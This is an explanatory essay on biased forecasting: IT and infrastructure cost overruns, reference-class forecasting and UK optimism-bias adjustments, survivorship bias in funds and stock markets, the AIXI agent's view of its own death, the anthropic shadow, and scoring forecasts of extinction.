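Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, examined 1,355 public-sector information-technology (IT) projects and found that the typical one had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than planned.

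The danger lies in the largest overruns. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) studied 5,392 IT projects, of which 4,677 had cost results, according to their *Author's clarification* (2023). About 40% of these went over budget, and 11% cost more than twice their budget. A manager who assumed that costs followed a bell curve centred on the budget, with a standard deviation of 30%, would expect only about one project in 2,300 to cost more than double.

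Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the overruns follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a given size falls by the same factor each time the size doubles. If a quarter of the projects that go over budget cost more than twice their budget, about one in 16 will cost more than four times and one in 64 more than eight times. They suggest this happens because the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so a fault in one can force changes in many others. They produced such chain reactions in a computer simulation, which shows that the explanation is possible but not that it is correct.

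Raising every budget by the average overrun corrects the total for a large group of projects, but does much less for an organisation with only one. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* reports an average cost overrun of 200% among one in six IT projects. If one project in six cost three times its £12 million budget and the rest finished on budget, the average cost would be £16 million. A government with hundreds of such projects could set aside £16 million for each and have about the right total, but a company that did the same for its only project would have a one in six chance of being £20 million short. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that badly managed IT projects helped bankrupt the American retailer Kmart and the British company Auto Windscreens.

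### Choosing a budget from past projects

Reference-class forecasting is a way to take the outside view, which Kahneman and Tversky recommended as a remedy for the planning fallacy. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) divides it into three steps. Here is how they would work for a new project with an estimated cost of £100 million:

1. The planner finds a reference class, a set of similar past projects. This example uses ten, but a real class should be much larger.
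2. The planner divides each project's final cost by its estimate and puts the results in order: 0.95, 1.00, 1.05, 1.10, 1.15, 1.25, 1.35, 1.50, 1.80 and 3.00.
3. The planner decides what chance of overrun to accept and finds the ratio that this share of past projects exceeded. Five of the ten exceeded 1.15, two exceeded 1.50 and one exceeded 1.80. A budget of £115 million therefore has a 50% chance of overrun, £150 million has a 20% chance and £180 million has a 10% chance.

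The average ratio is 1.415, so a planner who wanted to match the average would budget £141.5 million. Three of the ten past projects had higher ratios than that.

A budget with a 10% chance of overrun doesn't indicate how large the overrun would be. *Neglecting the risks of a project* (Pannell, 2024) reports that the Scottish Parliament building cost £431 million against an original budget of £40 million. If the worst project in the class had gone as badly, the average would rise to about £219 million, but the budget with a 10% chance of overrun would still be £180 million. A planner who could not survive the worst case needs to consider its size as well as its probability.

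With real data, the extra money needed to guard against overruns can be large. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) considers a British rail project with an estimated cost of £4 billion. It would need another £1.6 billion to bring the chance of overrun down to 50%, or another £2.7 billion to bring it down to 10%.

This method multiplies every estimate in a class by the same number, so it doesn't show which of two rail projects is more likely to go wrong. The version in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) combines the planner's own estimate with the class average, as Kahneman and Tversky recommended.

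Choosing a reference class takes judgement, because a broad class may include projects with different risks and a narrow one may have too few projects to show rare, extreme outcomes. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that the American Planning Association recommends reference class forecasting for unusual projects such as stadiums and museums. Planners of these projects have the greatest need for an outside view but the most difficulty finding similar cases.

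### Tests of the method and official practice

Most published evaluations of reference class forecasting are favourable. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024), the British government's guidance on transport costs, lists several. Bayram and Al-Jabouri found that reference classes improved cost forecasts for 420 building projects in Turkey, and Batselier and Vanhoucke found that they outperformed two other forecasting methods on 56 projects. Another favourable evaluation comes from Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy the department hired to prepare *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, the source of its current adjustments. These studies are good evidence that the method improves forecasts on past data, but they do not show whether larger budgets change managers' behaviour, for example by making them less careful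 with money.

The department raises cost estimates by a percentage that depends on the type of project and how far planning has advanced:

| Type | First business case | Outline business case | Full business case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 46% | 23% | 20% |
| Rail | 56% | 33% | 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 55% | 32% | 28% |
| Stations and other buildings | 70% | 48% | 44% |
| IT | 69% | 50% | 42% |

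An IT system with an early estimate of £10 million would therefore enter the appraisal at £16.9 million. Planners must also test other percentages. The department's *Forthcoming change* (2026), which lists revisions to match new Treasury guidance, does not alter these figures.

That new guidance, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), covers all British government spending proposals. It requires planners to raise their estimates of cost and time and lower their estimates of benefits from the outset. Each adjustment should be based on the average error in past forecasts by the organisation or similar bodies, and organisations without such data can use generic figures. The transport guidance applies fixed percentages only to construction and other investment costs, and asks planners to use sensitivity tests to examine optimism about benefits. For rail, where average benefits fell 34% short,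 this approach could leave much of the error in the central forecast.

As planners learn about a project's particular risks, they can pay to prevent some of them and reduce the general adjustment. If a £4 million ground survey removed a third of the risk behind a £30 million adjustment, the planner would add £4 million to the project's cost and cut the adjustment to £20 million. The Treasury says the organisation should normally hold the remaining adjustment itself instead of giving it to the project, which should limit the temptation to spend it.

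The Treasury also explains how to find a P90 cost, the amount that only one in ten similar projects exceeds. It warns that such figures often miss rare, extreme outcomes and advises planners to consider those separately.

TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017) reports that the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries objected to large automatic adjustments, arguing that they distort comparisons between projects and can lead to projects being rejected. The Australian Transport and Infrastructure Council's guidance, *Optimism bias*, puts more weight on improving the original estimates and uses the adjustments to test how robust a proposal is.

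### Forecasts of income that assume success

Business plans often list the income a project will bring in if it works. Pannell gives the example of farmers who want to build a plant to make flour from lupin seeds. Their plan looks highly profitable until a consultant asks whether the equipment can handle lupins, whether anyone will buy the flour, and whether the town has enough water. Pannell has reviewed many such appraisals and says almost all of them contained assumptions that seemed too optimistic, often including too low a chance of failure.

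Venture capitalists often allow for failure by using a high discount rate. At 3.5% a year, the Treasury's standard rate for the first 30 years, £100 million in 20 years is worth about £50 million today. Drug developers more often multiply the income from a successful drug by its chance of reaching the market. A planner can also list the outcomes of success and failure separately and weight each by its probability.

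A hypothetical technology has a 60% chance of working, and a test in the first year will show whether it does. One use of it would pay £100 million in year 2, and another would pay £100 million in year 20. The site will also need a £100 million clean-up in year 20, whether or not the technology works. An investor who allows for failure only through the discount rate would need a rate of 33.6% to value the year-2 payment correctly. The table gives present values in millions of pounds.

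| Correction | Income in year 2 | Income in year 20 | Clean-up in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 50.3 | −50.3 |
| Discount rate of 33.6% | 56.0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Multiply everything by 0.6 | 56.0 | 30.2 | −30.2 |
| Model success and failure separately | 56.0 | 30.2 | −50.3 |

Discounting at the high rate values the distant income at about a hundredth of what it should be. It is equivalent to assuming that the project has a 22.5% chance of failing every year, which would leave it a 0.6% chance of surviving 20 years. That assumption might suit a business that a competitor could destroy at any time, but all of this project's risk comes in the first year. The high rate also reduces the present value of the clean-up cost to almost nothing, so it favours projects whose costs come late.

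Replying to a reader of his essay, Pannell rejects high discount rates because they hide the real risk and impose assumptions that are probably unrealistic. He prefers to include the risk of failure explicitly, and suggests scaling down the expected benefits as a simple way to do this. This works if failure brings no benefits and the planner counts all the costs separately.

Suppose a drug will be worth £100 million if regulators approve it, the chance of approval is 40%, and the trials cost £30 million. The expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 30, or £10 million. A company that instead multiplied its net gain from success by 0.4 would get £28 million, because it would leave out the money spent on trials that fail. If each failure also cost £20 million in compensation, the true expected value would be −£2 million. Ranking plans by pS also leaves out losses from failure.

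An explicit model can also make a project look better. If the first £10 million of trials would identify half of all drugs as failures, the company could stop testing those drugs and save the other £20 million on each. Average spending would fall from £30 million to £20 million, and the expected value would rise to £8 million. The Treasury recommends decision trees for choices like this, where planners can learn something before they commit the rest of the money.

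### Why the forecasts are too low

Optimism is only one possible explanation for overruns. Flyvbjerg and Bester describe a chief executive who blamed a high-speed rail line's overrun on delays, difficult ground and rising prices. They told the executive that these were only the immediate causes. Such problems are common, so the real mistake was to plan as though this line would avoid them.

Planners may also understate costs deliberately to win approval. Flyvbjerg and Bester call this strategic misrepresentation, and cite executives who pleaded guilty to fraud after misleading investors about the cost and completion date of two nuclear reactors in South Carolina. Better forecasting methods would do little to stop planners who already know their figures are wrong, and a promoter who expects the government to add 56% can submit a lower estimate. Flyvbjerg and Bester therefore also recommend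 independent audits and penalties for very inaccurate forecasts.

A third explanation is that the project changed. If a city adds two stations to a rail line, both the cost and the benefit rise, and the original forecast may have been accurate for the original line. Flyvbjerg and Bester answer that planners should expect such changes. That is a good reason to budget for them, but it does not make every addition a forecasting error.

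Overruns can occur even when every estimate is honest and unbiased, because of the optimizer's curse. Suppose a client always accepts the lowest of three bids and pays the true cost. If the bids have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10% of that cost, the client will pay about 9% more in total than the winning bids. Governments that choose the projects with the most attractive forecasts face the same problem. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge this possibility, but they cannot rule it out with their data because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have cost.

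Forecasts showed no improvement over the 86 years of data. Deception could explain this, since honest forecasters should learn from their mistakes. But selection would also produce a steady overrun, and so would planners' tendency to think that their own project is different.

Critics of Flyvbjerg's work, including Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, argue that much of the overrun comes from measuring against an early estimate, made before designers have settled what to build. Flyvbjerg and Bester reply that the early estimate is the one to test because decision-makers relied on it. They also say that some rival studies mix estimates from different stages and drop extreme cases, and they exclude those studies from their data. The early estimate is the right baseline for someone deciding whether to approve a project, while a later one is better for judging how well a contractor controlled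 costs.

The sample is another weakness. Flyvbjerg and Bester used every project with good enough records, rejecting about a quarter of the cost data and half of the benefit data they found. They think well-managed projects keep better records, which would make true overruns larger than their figures. But auditors and journalists may take more interest in disasters, which would make true overruns smaller.

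A project can cost more than its estimate without exceeding the money available. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* points out that the usual comparison leaves out the planner's allowance for unexpected costs. Rail costs rose by only 7% on average between planning stages when those allowances and the official adjustments were included.

### Whether ignorance of the difficulties can help

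In 1967, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ingenuity. If they knew about the difficulties, they would refuse to start. Because they don't know, they start, get into trouble and find solutions they would not otherwise have looked for. Hirschman called this the Hiding Hand.

Some projects run over budget but exceed their forecast benefits by even more. The Great Belt toll bridge in Denmark cost 45% more than planned but brought 90% more benefits, and a light-rail line from Karlsruhe to Bretten in Germany overran by 78% but exceeded its forecast benefits by 158%. However, Flyvbjerg and Bester found that in 80% of projects, extra benefits did not make up for the extra cost, and the losses in that group outweighed the gains in the rest.

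This is strong evidence against relying on the Hiding Hand, but it does not show that most of the projects were mistakes. With the average errors for rail, a line that planners expected to return £3 for every £1 spent would still return about £1.41, though one expected to return £2 would return only 94 pence. The data also cover only the benefits that planners set out to achieve, usually in the first year, so they would miss a new skill or industry that grew out of solving the project's problems. Flyvbjerg and Bester defend using first-year results by pointing out that low early benefits rarely catch up. More than five years after opening, the Channel Tunnel had only 45% of the train passengers forecast for its first year.

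### When records make planners too pessimistic

A planner who corrects new estimates using the average error in past projects may reject good projects. In *Naive Calibration*, Antler and Bachi (2024) show how this can happen even when the original estimates are unbiased.

In their example, an entrepreneur considers projects whose revenue is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each estimate is either exactly right or a random number from the same range. Suppose both are equally likely and every project costs 0.4. At first the entrepreneur trusts the estimates and approves every project estimated to earn at least 0.4. The approved projects are estimated to earn 0.7 on average but actually earn 0.6, because some of the high estimates were random.

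The entrepreneur concludes that estimates are 0.1 too high and subtracts 0.1 from each new one, so only projects with an original estimate of at least 0.5 are approved. The average error among these is 0.125, which raises the cutoff to 0.525. An earlier version of the paper (2022) follows this process to its limit, which in this example is a cutoff of about 0.53.

The right cutoff is 0.3. Half of all estimates are random, so the best forecast is halfway between the estimate and the overall average of 0.5. A project with an estimate of 0.3 should therefore earn 0.4 and break even.

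| Rule | Lowest estimate approved | Average profit per proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Best forecast | 0.30 | 0.123 |
| Trust the estimate | 0.40 | 0.120 |
| Subtract the average past error | 0.53 | 0.109 |

The entrepreneur is wrong to subtract the same amount from every estimate. On average, the highest estimates are too high and low ones are too low, but the records contain few low estimates because the entrepreneur rejected those projects.

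In other cases, the same crude correction is better than none. Antler and Bachi give an example where true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution and each project costs 1. The right cutoff for estimated value is then 2. Trusting the estimates sets the cutoff at 1, which lets in many bad projects. The crude correction sets it at about 2.34 and earns more than trusting the estimates.

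Antler and Bachi name the British transport adjustments as an example of this type of correction. Their result matters most for decisions about borderline projects. If a government has chosen its projects in the same way as before, the average past error is a sensible guide to how much money the whole group will need. Planners deciding whether to approve a project would do better to work out how results vary with the size of the estimate, as Kahneman and Tversky's formula does. Keeping the estimates for rejected projects would also show how unusual the approved ones were.

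Incomplete records can also cause the opposite error. Antler and Bachi describe a model by Philippe Jehiel in which the records contain the results of past projects but not the original estimates. An entrepreneur makes a fresh estimate for each completed project, then judges a new proposal by how the projects with the same estimate turned out. Those projects had all passed an earlier check, so they did better on average than an unchecked proposal would, and the entrepreneur approves too many proposals.

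## Estimating danger from records that only survivors leave

Some failures leave records, such as the accounts of a railway that went over budget, but a ship that sinks with everyone aboard may leave none. A planner who relies on survivors' records can therefore allow for failure in the calculation and still underestimate how likely it is. Researchers can measure this error for investment funds, because they can trace the funds that closed. They disagree about whether it also distorts estimates of the risk of human extinction.

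### Two kinds of clean record

Suppose each voyage on a route has an independent chance p of ending in a wreck that kills everyone. A port lists 100 ships as they leave and later learns that all of them arrived. The probability of this result is (1 − p)^100, which is 37% if p is 1% and about 5% if p is 3%. In general, n trials without a failure rule out any risk above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, because

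(1 − 3/n)^n ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

Plan A from the first section beats Plan B only if it fails less than once in 246 attempts. A planner would need 736 runs without a failure to be confident that Plan A's failure rate is that low.

Now suppose a researcher interviews 100 captains who completed the voyage. All of them survived, but that would be true however dangerous the route was. The port's clean list is about 14,000 times as probable if p is 1% as if p is 10%, whereas the captains' survival is equally probable either way. Interviewing another thousand would not help the researcher, who needs to know how many ships set out.

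### Investment funds that closed

Investment companies often close funds that perform badly or merge them into better ones, and many databases list only the funds still operating. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers 2,071 American share funds from 1962 to 1995, including those that disappeared. The table shows average monthly returns relative to a benchmark that allows for the kinds of shares each group held.

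| Funds | Number | Monthly return relative to benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Still operating in 1995 | 1,346 | −0.07% |
| Closed or merged | 725 | −0.33% |
| All | 2,071 | −0.15% |

Someone who studied only the surviving funds would overestimate the average return by 0.08 percentage points a month, or about 1 point a year. The true error is probably slightly larger, because 53 of the missing funds left no record of their returns.

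The error grows with the length of the record, from 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples to about 1 percentage point a year in samples longer than 15 years. Companies seem to judge funds on several years of results. A one-year sample of survivors therefore includes poor returns from funds that will close later, while the early returns in a long sample come only from funds that passed every later review. Carhart and colleagues prove that the error would not depend on the length of the sample if companies judged each fund only on its latest year.

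An earlier paper also titled *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, 1997) cites other estimates of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4 points a year. The lowest comes from studies that estimated returns from the shares funds held, and the highest from a study of funds that had lasted ten years. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, by the investment company Dimensional, reports a gap of 0.10 points a month in data from 1991 onward. These figures need not conflict, since the studies used different periods and measures.

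The best correction is a complete register that starts before anyone knows which funds will survive. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, followed every fund that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged, they used the merger terms to work out what its investors received.

Even a complete register can mislead someone who averages it incorrectly. Suppose every fund gains or loses 1% each year with equal probability, and closes if it loses in its first year. After two years, half the funds have an average annual return of −1%, a quarter have 1% and a quarter have 0%. The mean of these averages is −0.25%, although no fund had a tendency to lose money. Weighting every year of every fund equally gives the correct answer, zero.

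### Stock markets that survived

Whole stock markets can also disappear, as Russia's did after the 1917 revolution. Economists usually use data from the American market, which survived, to measure how much more shares return than safe investments. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, argue that this reliance on a surviving market could help explain the equity premium puzzle, which is that American shares have beaten safe investments by more than standard theories of risk can easily justify.

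In their model, as Goetzmann (2000), in *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History*, describes it, prices move at random and a market vanishes if they fall to a certain level. Suppose the logarithm of the price has no tendency to rise or fall. Among markets that survive for a very long time, it will still appear to grow each year by about

σ²/x

where σ is the market's annual volatility and x is the natural logarithm of the current price divided by the closing level. With a volatility of 20% and a closing level at half the starting price, the apparent growth is 5.8% a year at first. It falls to 1.9% once the price is eight times the closing level. Doubling the volatility would quadruple both figures. This matches two results in *Survival*: among survivors, riskier investments appear to earn more, and average returns are higher near the beginning of the record than near the end.

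In *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Jorion and Goetzmann (1999) collected share prices from 39 markets to see how unusual the American record is. From 1921 to 1996, American prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, while the median for other countries was 0.8%. Over 75 years, excluding dividends, the American rate multiplies an investment by about 23 and the median rate by less than 2.

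The median gives a tiny market as much weight as a large one. When Goetzmann weighted the other countries by the size of their economies, their prices rose by 3.39% a year, less than one percentage point below the American rate. He concludes that this gap is too small to explain the puzzle, but that forecasts based only on American history may be too optimistic.

The error can be much larger in markets that closed and later reopened. Goetzmann reports that 11 emerging markets with older records returned an average of 1.3% a year before international investors regarded them as open and 23.7% a year afterwards. Some of that difference may reflect real economic change.

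Li and Xu (2002) argue in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle* that the American figures contain little survival bias, because a large bias would require an unrealistically high chance of market failure. A rough calculation supports this. If failed markets lose everything, 53% of markets would have to fail for survivors' average final value to overstate the true average by 1% a year over 75 years, and 89% would have to fail for it to overstate the average by 3% a year.

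A small error in the average can hide a serious tail risk. LeCompte's *Stocks for the Long Run Internationally* summarises a 2020 study by Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty that simulated 30-year investments using records from 39 developed countries. A dollar grew to $7.34 with the international data and $8.03 with American data, but the chance of losing money after inflation was 12.1% with the international data and almost zero with the American.

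### The peso problem

A complete record can also contain no disasters because it is too short. Economists call this the *peso problem*. Mexico kept the peso fixed against the dollar for more than twenty years, but peso deposits paid higher interest than dollar deposits. The extra interest seemed risk-free until Mexico devalued the peso in 1976. Investors had apparently been demanding it as compensation for the risk of a devaluation, which did not yet appear in the data.

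Suppose a currency has a 5% chance each year of losing 40% of its value. Lenders need about 2 percentage points of extra interest to break even. There is a 60% chance that ten years will pass without a devaluation, and an economist who studied only those years would think lenders had earned the extra 2 points without taking any risk. Similarly, American shareholders may have demanded high returns because they feared a disaster that never came. If the chance of that disaster was 2% a year, there was a 22% chance of avoiding it for 75 years.

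Li and Xu's objection does not rule out this possibility, since a disaster can ruin shareholders without closing the market. The peso problem also differs from survivorship bias because more data can solve it. If any devaluation would appear in the record, each additional year without one is evidence of a lower risk. But ten such years rule out, with 95% confidence, only annual risks above 26%.

### An ideal learner that expects to survive

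AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler ones more initial weight, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Some of these programs may stop producing output, so the probabilities of the agent's possible next observations can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

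For each risky environment, AIXI also considers a safe version in which death is impossible and every other outcome is proportionally more likely. Suppose the true risk of death is 1% per step and AIXI initially considers both versions equally likely. Each step it survives lowers the odds on the risky version by 1%, so after 500 steps it considers the safe version about 150 times as likely as the risky one. Only its own death would be evidence against the safe version, and it cannot learn from that.

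Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk of death along its actual path approaches zero, whatever the true risk. AIXI may still expect to die if it acts differently. In their example, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. An agent that never jumps cannot tell the risky environment from an otherwise identical one where jumping is safe, because the safe action has the same results in both.

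AIXI uses Bayes' rule correctly. Imagine 100,000 such agents, half in a safe environment and half facing a 1% risk of death per step. After 500 steps, all 50,000 in the safe environment are alive, along with about 330 of the others. A survivor with no other information is right to be 99% sure it is safe. But the 330 are wrong, and each still faces a 1% risk of death at every step. A designer who puts an agent in a dangerous environment can't rely on it to learn of the danger from its own survival.

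This result has limited implications for real agents. No computer can run AIXI, and Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can build may behave differently. The theorem also describes only what happens eventually. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 per step, surviving 10,000 steps lowers the odds on the risky version only to about 37% of their starting value.

The model also gives death a value of zero without anyone choosing that value, just as multiplying S by p gives failure a value of zero. An agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if all its rewards are positive and seek it if they are all negative. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question whether the missing probability means death in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, because it could instead reflect ignorance about what happens next.

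In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the run first. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, and the weight halves with each later step. If the end of a run is death, with no further reward, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3 and always choosing the safe one is worth 1. If the agent instead treats the rest of the run as unknown and assumes the lowest possible reward, 1 per step, the risky action is worth 4/3 and looks better.

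Like AIXI, real agents cannot learn from their own deaths. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that an agent can infer from gaps in its experience that people sometimes pause it, but its past contains no example of permanent termination. Developers, however, usually train an agent over many runs and can record the ones that ended in disaster, as long as they don't discard failures before training.

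An agent that has to learn in a single life needs another source of warnings. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), no algorithm can guarantee avoiding every trap in an arbitrary environment. Most learning methods with proven performance assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes during training. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proposes an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, but its safety is limited by the mentor's knowledge of the dangers.

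### The anthropic shadow

Humanity has also survived every danger it has faced. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people therefore underestimate the risk of disasters that could have prevented their existence, such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions. The "shadow" is the set of past events that nobody could have lived to discover.

Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some past period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Given that humanity exists today, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the catastrophe happened at

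PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues divide P by this result to get an overconfidence factor:

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

Suppose a catastrophe has probability P of occurring, and observers have probability Q of surviving it. If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, survivors have a 1/11 chance of finding a catastrophe in their past. Survivors who used 1/11 as their estimate of P would be too low by a factor of 5.5, and this factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. "Anthropic Shadow" concludes that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly cause extinction.

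The physicists Hut and Rees argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody would be here to notice if the rays had done so.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) accepts the formula but denies that it shows a bias. The formula correctly implies that someone who already knew P should expect to find fewer catastrophes in the past than P suggests. But someone estimating P also has to consider how unlikely survival would have been if P were high.

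Suppose humanity has lived through 11 periods with one catastrophe, and Q is 0.1. The table compares two possible values of P.

| | P = 1/11 | P = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% |
| Chance of exactly one catastrophe, given survival | 9.9% | 39% |
| Chance of surviving with exactly one catastrophe | 3.9% | 0.05% |

Someone who takes survival for granted uses the second row, which favours the higher risk by about 4 to 1. Thomas uses the third row, which favours the lower risk by about 72 to 1. For any record of k catastrophes in n periods, the probability in the third row is proportional to

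P^k (1 − P)^(n−k) Q^k

The factor Q^k is the same for every P, so the value of P that best fits the evidence is the observed frequency, k/n. The possibility of extinction does not change this estimate.

The two sides therefore disagree about whether humanity's survival is evidence about P or only a condition for collecting evidence. In Thomas's example, a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but this is little evidence about the diet, because the researcher was looking for survivors. If the researcher had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence. Ćirković and colleagues treat humanity like the people sought out at 100, while Thomas treats it like the group chosen in advance.

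To defend this choice, Thomas imagines a Martian who has watched Earth from nearby and whose existence does not depend on Earth's volcanoes. She can plainly count Earth's survival as evidence of low risk. A person on Earth may have the same information about both planets. They differ only in that one knows "I am the Martian" and the other knows "I am the human", and neither fact seems relevant to how often volcanoes erupt. *Against Anthropic Shadow* similarly objects that a present-day sign of past catastrophes gives no extra information to people who already know the historical record.

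Thomas's argument is more convincing. The general model in *Anthropic Shadow* multiplies the same factors as the formula above, so its best estimate of P is also the observed frequency. But Thomas relies on the disputed principle that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. The Martian comparison would also be weaker if the Martian had searched the galaxy for an inhabited planet and found Earth, since some planet might survive even if the risk were high.

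Whether survival counts as evidence makes a large practical difference. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. If survival counts, the 3/n rule limits the natural risk of extinction to about 1 in 67,000 a year, assuming constant risk. If survival does not count, and humans needed almost all that time to become able to study their past, the record sets no limit. Neither calculation covers new dangers such as engineered diseases.

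### Near misses and evidence from elsewhere

Survivors can also learn from disasters that nearly killed them. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago may have reduced humanity to around 1,000 people, according to Ćirković and colleagues. A planner can estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying the frequency of such events by the chance that each would be fatal. If one happens every 11 periods on average, the risk is 8.2% per period when 90% of them are fatal and 0.9% when 10% are.

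A planner cannot estimate from a short record what share of catastrophes would wipe out humanity, because humanity survived every event in it. On Thomas's view, surviving ten catastrophes would be strong evidence that fewer than half are fatal. With only one or two in the record, the planner needs a physical model of how an eruption affects the climate and food supply.

Records that would survive whatever happened on Earth give better evidence of how often disasters happen. Astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies and search directly for asteroids that might hit the Earth. Craters also last far longer on the Moon than on Earth, but scientists cannot yet date many of the Moon's craters precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusually violent period about 4 billion years ago. For stock markets, NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* describes an index by Goetzmann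 and Jorion that includes markets which no longer exist.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the ages of planets for the same purpose in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). If events that destroy whole regions of space were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests such events are rare. Thomas reports that their method rules out an average gap between these events of less than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence. Counting survival as evidence raises that limit to about 4.5 billion years.

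### Forecasts that nobody could score

Forecasters normally learn how accurate they are by comparing their predictions with what happened. Nobody could do this after human extinction. The Brier score, which penalises squared errors, usually rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is p but states x, the expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

which is lowest when x = p. If the event is extinction, nobody will be alive to apply the first penalty. The only penalty anyone can ever apply is x², so a forecaster who wants the best score should state zero regardless of what they believe.

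Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction this century and another gives 1%. If humanity survives, the second will score better, but no one could have recorded any other outcome. Even if survival counts as evidence, it favours the second forecaster by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1.

Bets on extinction have the same problem, because nobody could collect afterward. The more worried forecaster could take the money now and repay it with interest if humanity survives. This would show that both sides were serious, but the result would be no better a test of who was right. Researchers can instead score the same people on events that leave survivors, such as the size of the next epidemic. Good scores would be a reason to trust them somewhat more, though skill at predicting common events may not carry over to a disaster with no precedent.
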